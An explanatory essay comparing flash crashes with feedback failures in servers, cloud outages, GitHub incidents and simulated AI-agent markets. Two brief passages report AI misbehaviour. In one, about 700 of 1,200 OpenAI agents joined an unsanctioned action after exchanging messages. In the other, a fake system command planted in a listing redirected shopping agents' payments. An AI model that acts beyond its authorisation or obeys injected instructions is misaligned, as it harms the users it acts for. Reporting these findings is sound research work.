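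Hiding information from agents is a poor general remedy. When server A worked normally and Luna agents could see how many requests had gone to each server, all 16 chose A, the 10 that A rejected then went to B, and the 8 still waiting all returned to A. Groups without those counts finished sooner. But during an outage, agents could use the same counts to learn that A was working again. In one version of the experiment, Haiku agents missed 20% of their deadlines with the counts and 74% without them.

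Moving together also does no harm if the chosen server has enough room. When there were only six unfinished jobs, or nine with a second round to retry, all the Haiku agents still chose A and every job finished in time.

### Does diversity cause overload?

The server results suggest that agents should differ, but Neil Johnson, the physicist who counted very short crashes in share prices, reaches a less favourable conclusion about diversity. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), he had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request a resource with room for one to six of them, as seven electric cars might share a few chargers. If too many agents requested it, the system was overloaded.

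The agents ran on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which are tiny and several years old. Johnson chose them because small devices might run such models without an internet connection. Each model predicted the next demand figure from recent ones. Outside software turned the prediction into a probability that demand would fit within capacity, then adjusted that probability for the agent's disposition, a number from 0 to 1. An agent at 1 followed the forecast, and an agent at 0 did the opposite. Agents that could learn changed their dispositions in response to results.

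Diverse models that learned caused more overload than a simple baseline when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and almost none when there was room for more than about 60%. The crossover was also near one half with 11 and 15 agents. Letting agents form groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce and raised it when capacity was plentiful. Johnson concludes that a city with two chargers for seven cars should install identical cheap software, but one with five chargers should invest in diverse models that learn.

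The baseline doesn't justify that advice. Johnson labels it "identical" models, but he calculated it for agents that each decide independently and at random whether to make a request, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Setting that probability requires knowing both numbers, and the language-model agents knew neither. The calculation supports using well-chosen randomness more than it supports using identical software.

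The crossover at one half may also come largely from the design. The starting dispositions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so for every agent that followed a forecast, another opposed it. If the models made the same forecast, the average chance of a request would be exactly one half whatever the capacity, and about 3.5 of the seven agents would ask each time. Johnson does report that, in the version with groups, average demand stayed at 3 to 4 instead of rising with capacity. Coin flips alone produce a similar crossover:

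| How seven agents decide | Room for 2 | Room for 3 | Room for 4 | Room for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coins, chance = capacity/7 | 32% overload | 35% | 36% | 36% |
| Separate fair coins | 77% overload | 50% | 23% | 6% |
| One fair coin for all seven | 50% overload | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fair coins look bad when capacity is scarce because they produce too many requests, and they look good when it is plentiful because they leave some of it unused. No agent in this table learns or uses a language model.

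The table also helps reconcile the findings on diversity. Separate choices keep total demand close to its average, while identical choices push it to extremes. Staying close to the average prevents overload if average demand is below capacity, but means overload most of the time if it is above. In that second case, agents that all make the same choice at least leave some rounds without overload, though their overloads are worse. With room for two, agents that share a coin exceed capacity by an average of 2.5 requests a round, compared with 1.6 for those with separate coins. Diversity spreads demand but doesn't reduce it, so a system that receives too many requests on average needs a limit on requests first.

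El Farol's patrons avoided this problem because their forecasts responded to attendance, which brought the average to 60. The roads and servers also had enough or nearly enough total capacity, so spreading the agents out was most of the solution. Likewise, diversity among the AI traders in the last section helped only if their mistakes differed.

### More capable models at the bar

An earlier experiment seems to show that better models cause more overload. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents play a version of the El Farol game, in which each agent decides whether to go to a bar with limited room. An agent scored a point for going when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. In groups of four with room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the bar in 72.5%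 of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, the bar would have been overloaded in 31.25% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson suggest that models which reason alike make correlated choices. Like the AI traders' correlated mistakes, these don't average out. With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of total demand is 2.5 times what it would be for independent agents. But correlation alone can't explain the 72.5% overload rate. Every overloaded round had at least three requests, so average demand was at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, which is above the capacity of two. The larger models requested the resource too often, whether or not their choices were also correlated.

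The results for the different personalities that Mori and Johnson wrote into the prompts support the same conclusion. When three agents shared a bar with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. Three agents that each went 80% of the time, independently of one another, would overload it in about 90% of rounds. The comparison between large and small models is also uncertain, because the 43 runs differed in personality prompts and other settings as well as in model size, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge.

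### Which of these resembles a flash crash?

The experiments produced four kinds of failure, and they call for different remedies.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | The crowd moves back and forth between options | Roads without a broadcast |
| Lock-in | The crowd stays on the slower option | Roads with the warning |
| Overload | Total requests exceed total capacity | Optimistic agents at the bar |
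| Underuse | Some capacity is idle while agents elsewhere are turned away | Servers after a recovery |

Oscillation looks most like a flash crash. On the roads, a modest imbalance of 29:21 became 2:48 in a single day and then reversed. But the feedback is different, because an extra driver slows a road and gives others a reason to leave it, whereas a sale in a falling market can give others a reason to sell. Traffic swings between the roads because too many agents correct the imbalance at once. Each correction creates the next imbalance, so the roads don't recover as a market does after a flash crash.

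Lock-in has no rebound, and underuse of the servers wasted capacity, but no feedback loop made the waste grow. Overload could become more like a crash if agents responded to refusals by sending more requests, which would cause further refusals. This couldn't happen in the experiments because each agent could send at most one request per round. Ordinary software often has no such limit and may retry a failed request several times within seconds.

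## Have automated services outside finance failed this way?

Ordinary software has fallen into feedback loops many times without any AI agents. The two Amazon booksellers from the first section are about the smallest possible case, with one pricing program on each side. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted a spare copy of the book, watched the listings and recorded the prices. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) gives the first seller's multiplier as 0.9983, while Chiodo and Müller give 0.9963.

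The prices Eisen recorded show that the correct multiplier is 0.9983, not 0.9963. When he first looked, the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91 and the other cost 1.270589 times as much. If each program then changed its price twice, a multiplier of 0.9983 puts the more expensive copy at $3,536,674, within $2 of the $3,536,675.57 Eisen saw the next day. With 0.9963, the calculated price is about $14,000 too low. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.268, slightly more than the 1.266 in the first section.

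The more expensive copy reached its $23.7 million peak on 18 April 2011. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and the second program cut its price to $134.97 in response. At one round of price changes a day, the climb from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 days, so the programs may have run unsupervised for about seven weeks. Neither program had a price cap, and nothing in the loop would have brought the price back down. With both rules still in place after the drop, the climb would have started again. The loop did little harm because 15 used copies were on sale from $35.54.

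### How a short overload becomes a long one

Computer services more often get stuck because of retries. A program that gets no answer within a set time usually sends its request again. This helps if the first request was lost, but if the server is overloaded, it adds to the load. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, gives examples from Facebook of metastable failures, which are overloads that continue after their original cause has gone.

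Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second. Each client gives up after one second and tries again, at most twice, so one request can reach the server up to three times. Suppose also that whenever the server receives more requests than it can handle, the queue becomes so long that every answer arrives too late. A fault cuts the server's capacity to 250 requests a second for two seconds.

| Second | Capacity | Load with 300 new requests a second | Load with 450 | Load with 600 |
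|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 300 | 450 | 600 |
| 2 | 250 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,350 | 1,800 |

With 300 new requests a second, the server catches up as soon as the fault ends. With 450 or 600, it stays overloaded at full capacity and never again answers any request in time, although it handled these rates easily before the fault.

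How long the fault lasts also affects whether a server recovers. If it had lasted only one second, the server with 450 new requests would have faced a load of 900 in the next second and recovered. The server with 600 would still have got stuck, with a load of 1,200. Similarly, the order book in which market makers held back 10% of depth for each tick recovered from a fall of 7 ticks but not from one of 8.

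Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derive a load below which a service always recovers once the fault is over:

safe load = normal capacity / largest possible amplification

Amplification here is the factor by which feedback can increase the load, reduce the capacity, or both. In the example it is 3, so the safe load is about 333 requests a second. If clients can retry without limit, no load is safe. To restore the server receiving 600 new requests a second, its operators would have to reject nearly half of them for a few seconds, and could then accept them all again.

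Companies run their services above the safe load on purpose because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, a fast store of recent answers, can handle 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers then time out, and the cache stays empty because only successful answers refill it.

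The example server stays overloaded because it keeps working on requests from clients that have already given up. Retries alone would not keep it overloaded. If it refused excess requests immediately and worked only on those it could answer in time, it would complete 1,000 a second, which is more than the 600 new requests arriving each second, so the backlog would clear.

An operator can measure most of these quantities, but nobody knows how many of a market's bids will disappear in a crisis. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulators and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable.

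### How often services have failed this way

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that appeared to fit the pattern. One more from inside Twitter brought the total to 22, at 11 organizations. These included at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. Roughly 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and a spike in load played a part in about 35% of cases. Many of the outages lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

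Companies publish reports mostly on severe failures, and many reports lack detail, so Huang and colleagues had to judge for themselves what counted. Their figures show that the pattern recurs at very different companies, but not how common it is among all outages.

Engineers at Twitter were testing a service under peak load on a busy day when its job queue grew unusually long. The waiting jobs took up memory, so the software spent more time clearing out data it no longer needed. That slowed the jobs and made the queue even longer, with no retries involved. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes, until they restarted the service.

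Both kinds of loop closely resemble ones in markets. Retries add to the load on a server much as forced sales add to the selling, and the slowdown at Twitter reduced capacity much as market makers reduce depth when they cancel their bids. Brooker (2021), an engineer, liked the Bronson paper but thought it overstated how new the idea was, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known about such failures. If he is right, the resemblance has little to do with anything specific to servers or markets.

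A flash crash tends to reverse because low share prices give bargain hunters a reason to buy, whereas a metastable failure usually lasts until an engineer steps in, since nobody has a similar reason to lend capacity to a slow server.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage at AWS, which rents computing power and storage to other companies, began when two programs interfered with each other. It started in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

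DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names on the internet into numerical addresses. At AWS, a program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that updates continue if one of them fails. That night, the following happened:

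1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region.

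The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. This part of the outage came from a single conflict between two programs, each following a rule that made sense alone, rather than from a feedback loop.

The feedback came afterwards, in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software holds a lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While the database was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish and went back into the queue.

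AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The original fault was over, but EC2 made no progress, and the engineers had no established procedure for recovering it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every physical machine had a lease again.

A second backlog then built up in the software that sends network settings to new servers. Some servers went into service before their settings arrived and failed automatic health checks, although nothing was wrong with them. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, removed them after each failed check and restored them after the next successful one. This switching overloaded the health-check system. The resulting delays triggered an automatic safeguard that took still more capacity out of service until engineers disabled it at 9:36 a.m.

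Some trading firms' systems did much the same in May 2010, stopping automatically because prices were moving too fast to trust. Withdrawing is a sensible precaution for one firm or server, but when many withdraw at once on the same misleading signal, they remove capacity when it is scarcest.

The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and the original DNS fault accounted for a little over two and a half of them. The programs involved were conventional software with fixed rules, not AI agents.

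### Coding agents at GitHub

GitHub, where programmers store code and run automated tests on it, has reported rapid growth in traffic from AI agents. In *An update on GitHub availability*, published in April 2026, GitHub said it had set out in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February it was planning for 30 times its existing scale, mainly because the use of coding agents had accelerated sharply since December. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) again attributed the growth "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic work.

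Monthly commits (saved changes to code) by programmers and agents rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by August, according to a statement by Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, that Tsai (2026) quotes in *GitHub Outage*.

The table lists six GitHub incidents from 2026. The details come from GitHub's status entry *Incident with Copilot* (2026), the April update, and GitHub's monthly reports for April (GitHub, 2026) and August (GitHub, 2026).

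| Date | What went wrong | Cause | Feedback reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | About half of users saw agents fail when using one AI model in an editor | Usage limits set below demand | None |
| 9 April | About 84% of requests for new agent sessions met delays | A bug in the software that limits request rates | None |
| 27 April | Search stopped returning results | Probably an attack from a network of hijacked computers | None |
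| 6 August | Many automated jobs failed to start | A routine update briefly removed capacity | Machines kept retrying cancelled jobs |
| 17 August | Sign-ins failed across many services | A traffic peak, and software that failed to scale up | Retries multiplied requests |
| 26 August | Automated jobs failed or started late | A burst of events hit an almost full database | None |

The failures in February and on 9 April affected agents and their users. On 9 April, the wait for a new agent session reached 54 minutes, instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds.

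The August failures look more like those in the Huang study. On 6 August, GitHub was replacing software on machines that were already close to their limits, which briefly reduced capacity and overloaded the remaining machines. As they recovered, a hidden bug assigned cancelled jobs to the machines that run customers' tests, and those machines got stuck retrying the cancelled jobs instead of starting valid work. GitHub calls the result a "self-amplifying backlog". The incident lasted almost eleven hours.

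On 17 August, a new peak in traffic overloaded GitHub's load balancers in one data center, and the overload spread to the system that checks who is signing in. Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) points out that two kinds of retry then made things worse. GitHub's own software retried failed requests, which added to the load on the load balancers. Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, also had an undiscovered bug. When the editor was slow to get a temporary credential for GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, it could send many extra requests and keep repeating them.

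Requests to the token service rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. By the safe-load formula, a service whose clients can multiply its load tenfold is safe only if it normally runs below a tenth of its capacity. Engineers could not fix every programmer's editor during an outage, so they blocked the token requests and then gradually let them back in. According to GitHub's *Incident #6470*, attacks by programs copying data from the site in bulk also slowed the recovery.

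Fedorov described the 17 August outage and another as capacity failures. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who once worked on overload protection at Google, disagreed in a comment that Tsai reproduces. He argued that no system has infinite capacity, so the real fault is that GitHub's services collapse when overloaded instead of rejecting the least important requests. One of Tsai's readers, who manages such systems at work, doubted that GitHub could decide whose work is least important when its customers include large companies that all pay a great deal.

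Fedorov better explains why the trouble began, but Forero Cuervo better explains why it lasted so long. Extra capacity raises the safe load, but at GitHub's rate of growth, demand can use up a doubling of capacity in about four months. The worked example also shows that a server can fail its customers permanently even with more than enough capacity for all their original requests.

### Volume, or agents reacting to one another?

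GitHub's reports describe no cascade among deployed AI agents. Agents contributed to the overloads by sending a great many requests, as a similar increase in human programmers would have done. On 6 and 17 August, the overload triggered retries that added to the load. An editor that retries a slow request is reacting indirectly to everyone else who has slowed the service down, but these retries came from conventional code, not from a decision by an AI model.

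If volume is the only problem, doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the requests. If agents react to one another, each agent also sends more requests because the others have slowed the service. Telling these cases apart requires records of what each agent sent before and during the overload. GitHub's reports mostly give totals rather than each participant's activity, a limitation they share with the public trade feed in May 2010. An agent that responds to a failed request by trying another way to finish its task would look like ordinary new demand.

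This makes the lack of a documented cascade weak evidence that none has happened. The evidence also concerns just one company, and agents could have set off a cascade at another website or at a package registry (a library from which programs download shared code) without anyone publicly reporting it. The congestion experiments in the last section don't settle the question either, because they didn't allow for a flood of retries.

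A joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single unsanctioned action after exchanging messages (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The behaviour spread among the agents through communication, not competition for capacity.

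## Which features of order matching do not carry over?

A price fall in an order book depends on features that other shared systems may lack. Four of these systems are useful comparisons because AI agents already use them or probably soon will. Cloud companies rent out servers by the second or hour. Online services set interface quotas, which limit how many requests a customer's software can send, say 1,000 a minute. Programmers and their agents keep code in shared repositories, where each change builds on the last accepted version. In agent marketplaces, agents buy and sell for their owners.

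In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a marketplace of this kind with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. A customer's agent might search for a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating, message several restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay for one.

### Price, sequence and speed

In a crash, the public price links traders who know nothing about each other. One trader's sale changes the price that everyone else's software uses, including the software that determines whether a borrower must sell.

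Cloud computing once had a price like this, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) auctioned its spare servers. Petri's *Amazon Announces New EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* explains that the price moved to the highest unfilled bid, which made it quite volatile at times. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) announced a replacement that follows long-term supply and demand. The new prices adjust over days and weeks (Chelupati and Pary, *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*), too slowly to transmit a crash that lasts minutes.

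Quotas and repositories have no price that moves with demand. Agents learn about each other from delays and refusals, or from a status page. A status page can prompt many agents to act at once, as a price can, but it doesn't ration anything, because agents with urgent jobs and agents with trivial ones see the same page and send the same request.

An exchange's matching engine puts every order into a single sequence, which is why traders race for position. It also gives the exchange one place to stop trading, as CME's computers did for five seconds in May 2010. Repositories are fairly similar, because they accept changes to the main version one at a time, and an agent whose change arrives second may have to redo its work to fit the new version. Each cloud company tracks which customer has which server, but no engine covers all cloud companies, so nobody could pause Amazon, Google and Microsoft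 together. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, a central program handles every search, message and payment, but agents trading across many separate websites would have no such program.

Under price-time priority, a trader gets ahead by offering a better price, and speed matters only between orders at the same price. Quotas usually ignore price and let requests through until the limit is reached. In the two-server experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, a lottery chose among excess requests, so faster requests had no advantage.

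Microsoft's marketplace had no priority rule, but the agents in effect created one by taking the first offer that arrived. Bansal and colleagues found that first offers won 60 to 100% of the time, and that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Speed mattered more than price, instead of only breaking ties between equal prices. If real marketplaces worked this way, businesses would have the same reason to pay for speed as high-frequency traders do. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing.

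### Who supplies the capacity

The depth of an order book consists of other traders' offers, which they can cancel at no cost just when sellers need them.

A cloud company owns its machines, and they don't disappear when customers rush to use them. The company can still take them out of use, as AWS's health checks did in October 2025, but the cause then was a badly timed safety rule, not fear of a loss. Giving up a server also leaves more for the next customer, unlike cancelling a bid, which leaves less for the next seller.

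Order matching is a closer comparison when users of a resource supply each other. *BLAST* (2026) simulates agents that auction spare radio spectrum, the frequencies that wireless devices need. Its baseline agents follow simple rules and sell only when they own more capacity than they currently need. If they all needed more at the same time, the supply for sale would shrink as demand rose. Supply also shrinks when market makers withdraw, although they withdraw to avoid losses rather than to keep capacity for themselves.

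In one scenario, language-model agents completed 84 trades in auctions where the winner pays its own bid, compared with 25 for rule-based agents. Agents can trade the same capacity back and forth, as high-frequency traders did with contracts in 2010, so more trades don't necessarily mean that more capacity was available.

Quotas and repositories involve no borrowed positions, so no lender forces an agent to give up its quota because others are using theirs. The old AWS auction did force customers out, since AWS shut down a customer's server if the price rose above that customer's maximum. But this eased the shortage by freeing a server for someone else, whereas a forced sale of shares adds to the price fall that triggered it.

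### Identical units, bargain hunters and cancelled trades

E-mini contracts are identical, so one trader's sale changes the value of everyone's holdings. Computing power is less uniform, and rents for the same AI chip differ noticeably between providers and rental periods, as Yang reports in *CME to launch GPU compute futures on 5 October* (in Chinese). Computing power also can't be stored, so owners have no stockpile to sell in a panic, and nobody can buy hours while they are cheap and sell them the next week.

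Goods in a marketplace vary even more, and buyers may not be able to check them. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one fraudster controlled several of the 12 sellers. When the number of fraudulent sellers rose from three to nine, buyers' agents made fewer bids, falling from about ten a round to six. Buyers withdrew here too, but out of distrust of the listings rather than in response to falling prices.

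Bargain hunters have only a weak counterpart outside markets. An idle server attracts users who know about it, but nobody profits from repairing a broken repository the way a bargain hunter profits from buying at a low price.

Even when a profit is available, agents may be slow to take it, as buyers were in May 2010. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as sellers in a simulated market where demand could shift without warning. The models that had learned fastest before a shift were typically the slowest to revise their beliefs afterwards.

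Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of the 2010 crash because they had a record of each trade and could return the shares and the money. Some effects of AI agents' actions can't be reversed this way. A cloud company can refund a customer's bill, but the refund doesn't undo a missed deadline. Repositories keep old versions, so a change to code is easy to undo, but restoring the old version doesn't reverse what the code did while it was running. In Microsoft's marketplace, agents could send payments but couldn't issue refunds, though Bansal and colleagues mention refunds as a possible addition.

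| Feature | Role in a crash | Cloud computing | Interface quotas | Code repositories | Agent marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public price | Gives all traders the same signal | Posted prices that move slowly | No | No | Depends on the design |
| Central engine | Creates one sequence and one place to pause | Within each company | Within each service | Yes, for each main version | Only on a single platform |
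| Price-time priority | Rewards speed and a place near the front | Rarely | Arrival time, if anything | Arrival time | First offer, in Microsoft's tests |
| Free cancellation | Lets depth vanish | Often, but it frees capacity | Unused quota simply lapses | Authors can withdraw changes | Usually until payment |
| Capacity from participants | Lets suppliers flee | No | No | Partly, where volunteers review changes | Yes |
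| Borrowed positions | Force sales as the price falls | No | No | No | Only if agents can borrow |
| Interchangeable units | Spread one sale's effect to all holders | Roughly, for the same chip | Yes, within one service | No | Seldom |
| Bargain hunters | Restore the price | Weak | No | No | Possible |
| Cancelled trades | Undo some of the losses | Refunds only | No | Code yes, its effects no | Depends on the rules |

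### Reasons to join and reasons to leave

These features matter mainly because of the incentives they create together. In a falling market, other people's selling gives each remaining holder more reason to sell, because the holder's shares are worth less, a lender may want its money back, and the sellers may know something the holder doesn't. Crowding on a road or server instead gives each user a reason to leave, because trips get slower or requests fail more often.

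Economists call an action a strategic complement if it becomes more attractive as others do it, and a strategic substitute if it becomes less attractive. Ownership explains much of the difference between selling shares and renting servers in this respect. A shareholder loses money when the price drops and can avoid further losses only by selling to somebody else, whereas a person who rents a server for an hour owns nothing that loses value when more customers arrive.

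The formula given earlier for drivers who overcorrect covers both incentives if r replaces 1 − g:

next disturbance = r × current disturbance

The disturbance could be 100 extra sales or 100 excess users on one server. The sign of r shows whether the response pushes in the same direction as the disturbance or the opposite one, and the size of r shows how strongly.

| r | Disturbance over four rounds | Pattern |
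|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100, 80, 64, 51 | Fades |
| 1.2 | 100, 120, 144, 173 | Runs away |
| −0.8 | 100, −80, 64, −51 | Swings and fades |
| −1.2 | 100, −120, 144, −173 | Swings ever more widely |

The branching ratio of forced sales is an r of this kind. Lock-in corresponds to an r close to 1, at which the crowd neither grows nor shrinks. Agents on the slower road had the same reason to leave it whether the run oscillated or got stuck, so the incentive alone doesn't determine the outcome. They apparently made different guesses in the two cases about what the others would do.

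A falling price leads some traders to sell, but it also attracts bargain hunters. In a market with plenty of bargain hunters and no borrowers or stop-loss orders, a drop would rarely feed on itself. Order matching turns a shortage of bids into a price drop, but the price keeps falling because of how people respond to that drop.

### When crowding attracts more crowding

An agent can leave a congested service only if it has an alternative. If it has none and faces a deadline, it may do better by sending more requests.

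In this example, nine agents each have one job, and a service can accept only six requests, which it picks at random without checking for duplicates. An agent can send its request once or twice, and the table shows the agent's chance of getting its job done.

| What the other eight agents send | Agent sends one request | Agent sends two requests |
|---|---|---|
| One request each | 67% | 87% |
| Two requests each | 35% | 57% |

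Sending two requests improves the agent's chance of getting its job done, whatever the others do, but it lowers the others' chances. If all nine agents send two, each has a 57% chance instead of 67%, and the service completes an average of 5.1 jobs instead of six because duplicates take up some of the places.

Retries are therefore an exception to the rule that crowding drives users away. They can also get out of control inside a market. Chiodo and Müller describe how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had forgotten to copy new code to a server, so the firm's software never recorded completed orders as complete and kept placing them again. This loop ran inside one company and didn't depend on other traders' reactions.

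Hoarding a shared resource can lead to something like a bank run. Suppose 20 agents share 100 server slots and each needs four. They use 80 slots and nobody waits. If each agent reserves two more in case of a shortage, they request 120 slots in total, and the provider has to refuse some requests even though the agents need only 80. The refusals make the shortage look real, which gives agents a reason to reserve even more.

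Whether this can happen depends on the service's rules. An agent's unused allowance of 1,000 requests a minute lapses, but a server it has reserved stays reserved even when idle.

Copying does not require scarcity. Suppose an agent publishes code with a hidden flaw and other agents reuse it. Each copy makes the code look more like standard practice to the next agent looking for an example. If each copy leads to more than one further copy on average, the flaw keeps spreading. The copies don't interfere with each other, so crowding never gives agents a reason to stop.

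Hammond and colleagues list this kind of error propagation among the risks of connecting many agents. It is uncertain how readily current models copy each other. In the Federal Reserve's experiment, models followed other traders less often than people did, but following a trade is different from reusing code that seems to work.

All three exceptions are more like a falling market than a crowded road, except that they don't rebound. For example, removing a flaw that agents have copied requires finding every copy.

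### What AI agents add

Traders in 2010 used programs from many firms. AI agents are more likely to share an underlying model, partly because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of copies. *Agentic Trading* warns that even separate models may produce similar strategies if they were trained on similar data.

Sharing a model can change the size of failures without changing how often the average agent fails. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance per day of misreading a notice and shutting down the service it runs. If their mistakes are independent, about ten services go down each day, and people get used to handling the outages. If all the agents read the same notice and always respond alike, all 1,000 services go down together on about one day in 100, and none go down on the other days.

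Agents also communicate in ordinary language, so their messages can contain plans, rumours or instructions. An order contains only a price, a quantity and whether someone wants to buy or sell. In some of Microsoft's tests, a restaurant's description included a fake system command telling customers' agents to choose it. With weaker models such as GPT-4o, this often redirected all payments to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. In an order book, nobody can write an order that takes control of another trader's program.

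Language models take seconds or minutes to decide, so most agents built on them would have missed the start of the pound's fall in 2016. Slower decisions give people more time to step in, but they also leave agents acting on older information, which makes overcorrection on a shared resource more likely. An agent can also avoid this delay by writing or starting an ordinary program that reacts in milliseconds.

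The most serious difference is that the effects of many AI agents' actions do not reverse themselves. A price has recovered as soon as people pay the old price again, but no similar process restores a deleted database or makes a leaked password secret again. A brief disturbance among agents could therefore do lasting damage even if the agents returned to normal within minutes, as prices do in a flash crash.

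Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that systemic risk depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern their agents. Factors include how much the agents differ, how much infrastructure they share and how visible they are to supervisors. Gong doesn't test most of this framework, but the experiments with roads and servers are consistent with it.

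### If agents adopt prices and auctions

Agents may not always share resources without prices. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which each user's agent receives the same budget in a special currency and bids for computing power, data or priority for its tasks. Agents would then learn how much others wanted a resource, as well as whether it was busy. They concede that a more capable agent might still get more out of the same budget.

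Such an auction would restore a public price and priority by price. It wouldn't create forced sales as long as agents spent a fixed budget on things they used immediately. If owners could lend the currency or exchange it freely for ordinary money, some would hold it as an investment. A drop in its value would then give them a reason to sell, and more of the market precedent would apply.

Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run financial programs, already puts an automatic price on shared computing. It processes transactions in blocks and aims to fill each block halfway. After every block, it adjusts the basic fee:

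new fee = old fee × [1 + 0.125 × (block size − target)/target]

A full Ethereum block is twice the target size, so it raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) found that the fee settles under some conditions and becomes chaotic under others. In practice, full and empty blocks often alternate.

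The average load is much steadier. One full and one empty block together multiply the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or about 0.984, so full blocks must slightly outnumber empty ones for the fee to stay level over time. They make up about 53.1% of the total, which makes the average block 6.3% larger than the target. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the long-run average can't exceed this. The actual excess was about 2.9% at first and 2.0% after Ethereum changed how it creates blocks. The fee therefore kept average use near the target without stopping the swings, which is good enough for users who can wait for the next block.

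Prices can also cause bunching. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated a million electricity users who saw one public price and waited for it to drop before doing flexible jobs such as washing. On average, 979 users were drawing power at any moment. The price was below half its average 0.14% of the time, but those moments accounted for 16% of all use, so demand during them averaged more than 100 times the overall mean.

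The electricity price in this model followed a preset path and didn't rise when demand jumped, so the peaks came from a shared signal and not from a feedback loop. A price that responded quickly to demand might have limited the peaks, while a delayed response could have moved them to another hour.

### Agents as buyers and sellers

Experiments with agent marketplaces have so far produced several failures, and most look unlike a flash crash. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used a simple order book to repeat a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one item per round and knew only their own price limit, which was between $0.75 and $3.25. In theory, six trades should take place at about $2.00, for total gains of $7.50.

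| Traders | Trades in the fifth round | Average price | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 91% |
| People, 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | Not reported |

The larger GPT model often improved its offers by one cent at a time, and rounds ended before buyers and sellers agreed on a price. Its market failed because there was too little trading, rather than a rush to sell. Agents also had nothing to lose from a falling price beyond one missed trade, so a crash could hardly have developed.

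A price war can create positive feedback without an order book, because a rival's price cut takes away customers and gives a shop a reason to cut its own price. Another part of *Agent Bazaar* simulated a year in which five shops run by AI agents sold the same product. It ran the market three times with each model, for a total of 15 shops per model. Thirteen went bankrupt with Gemini 3 Flash, ten with GPT-5.4, and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

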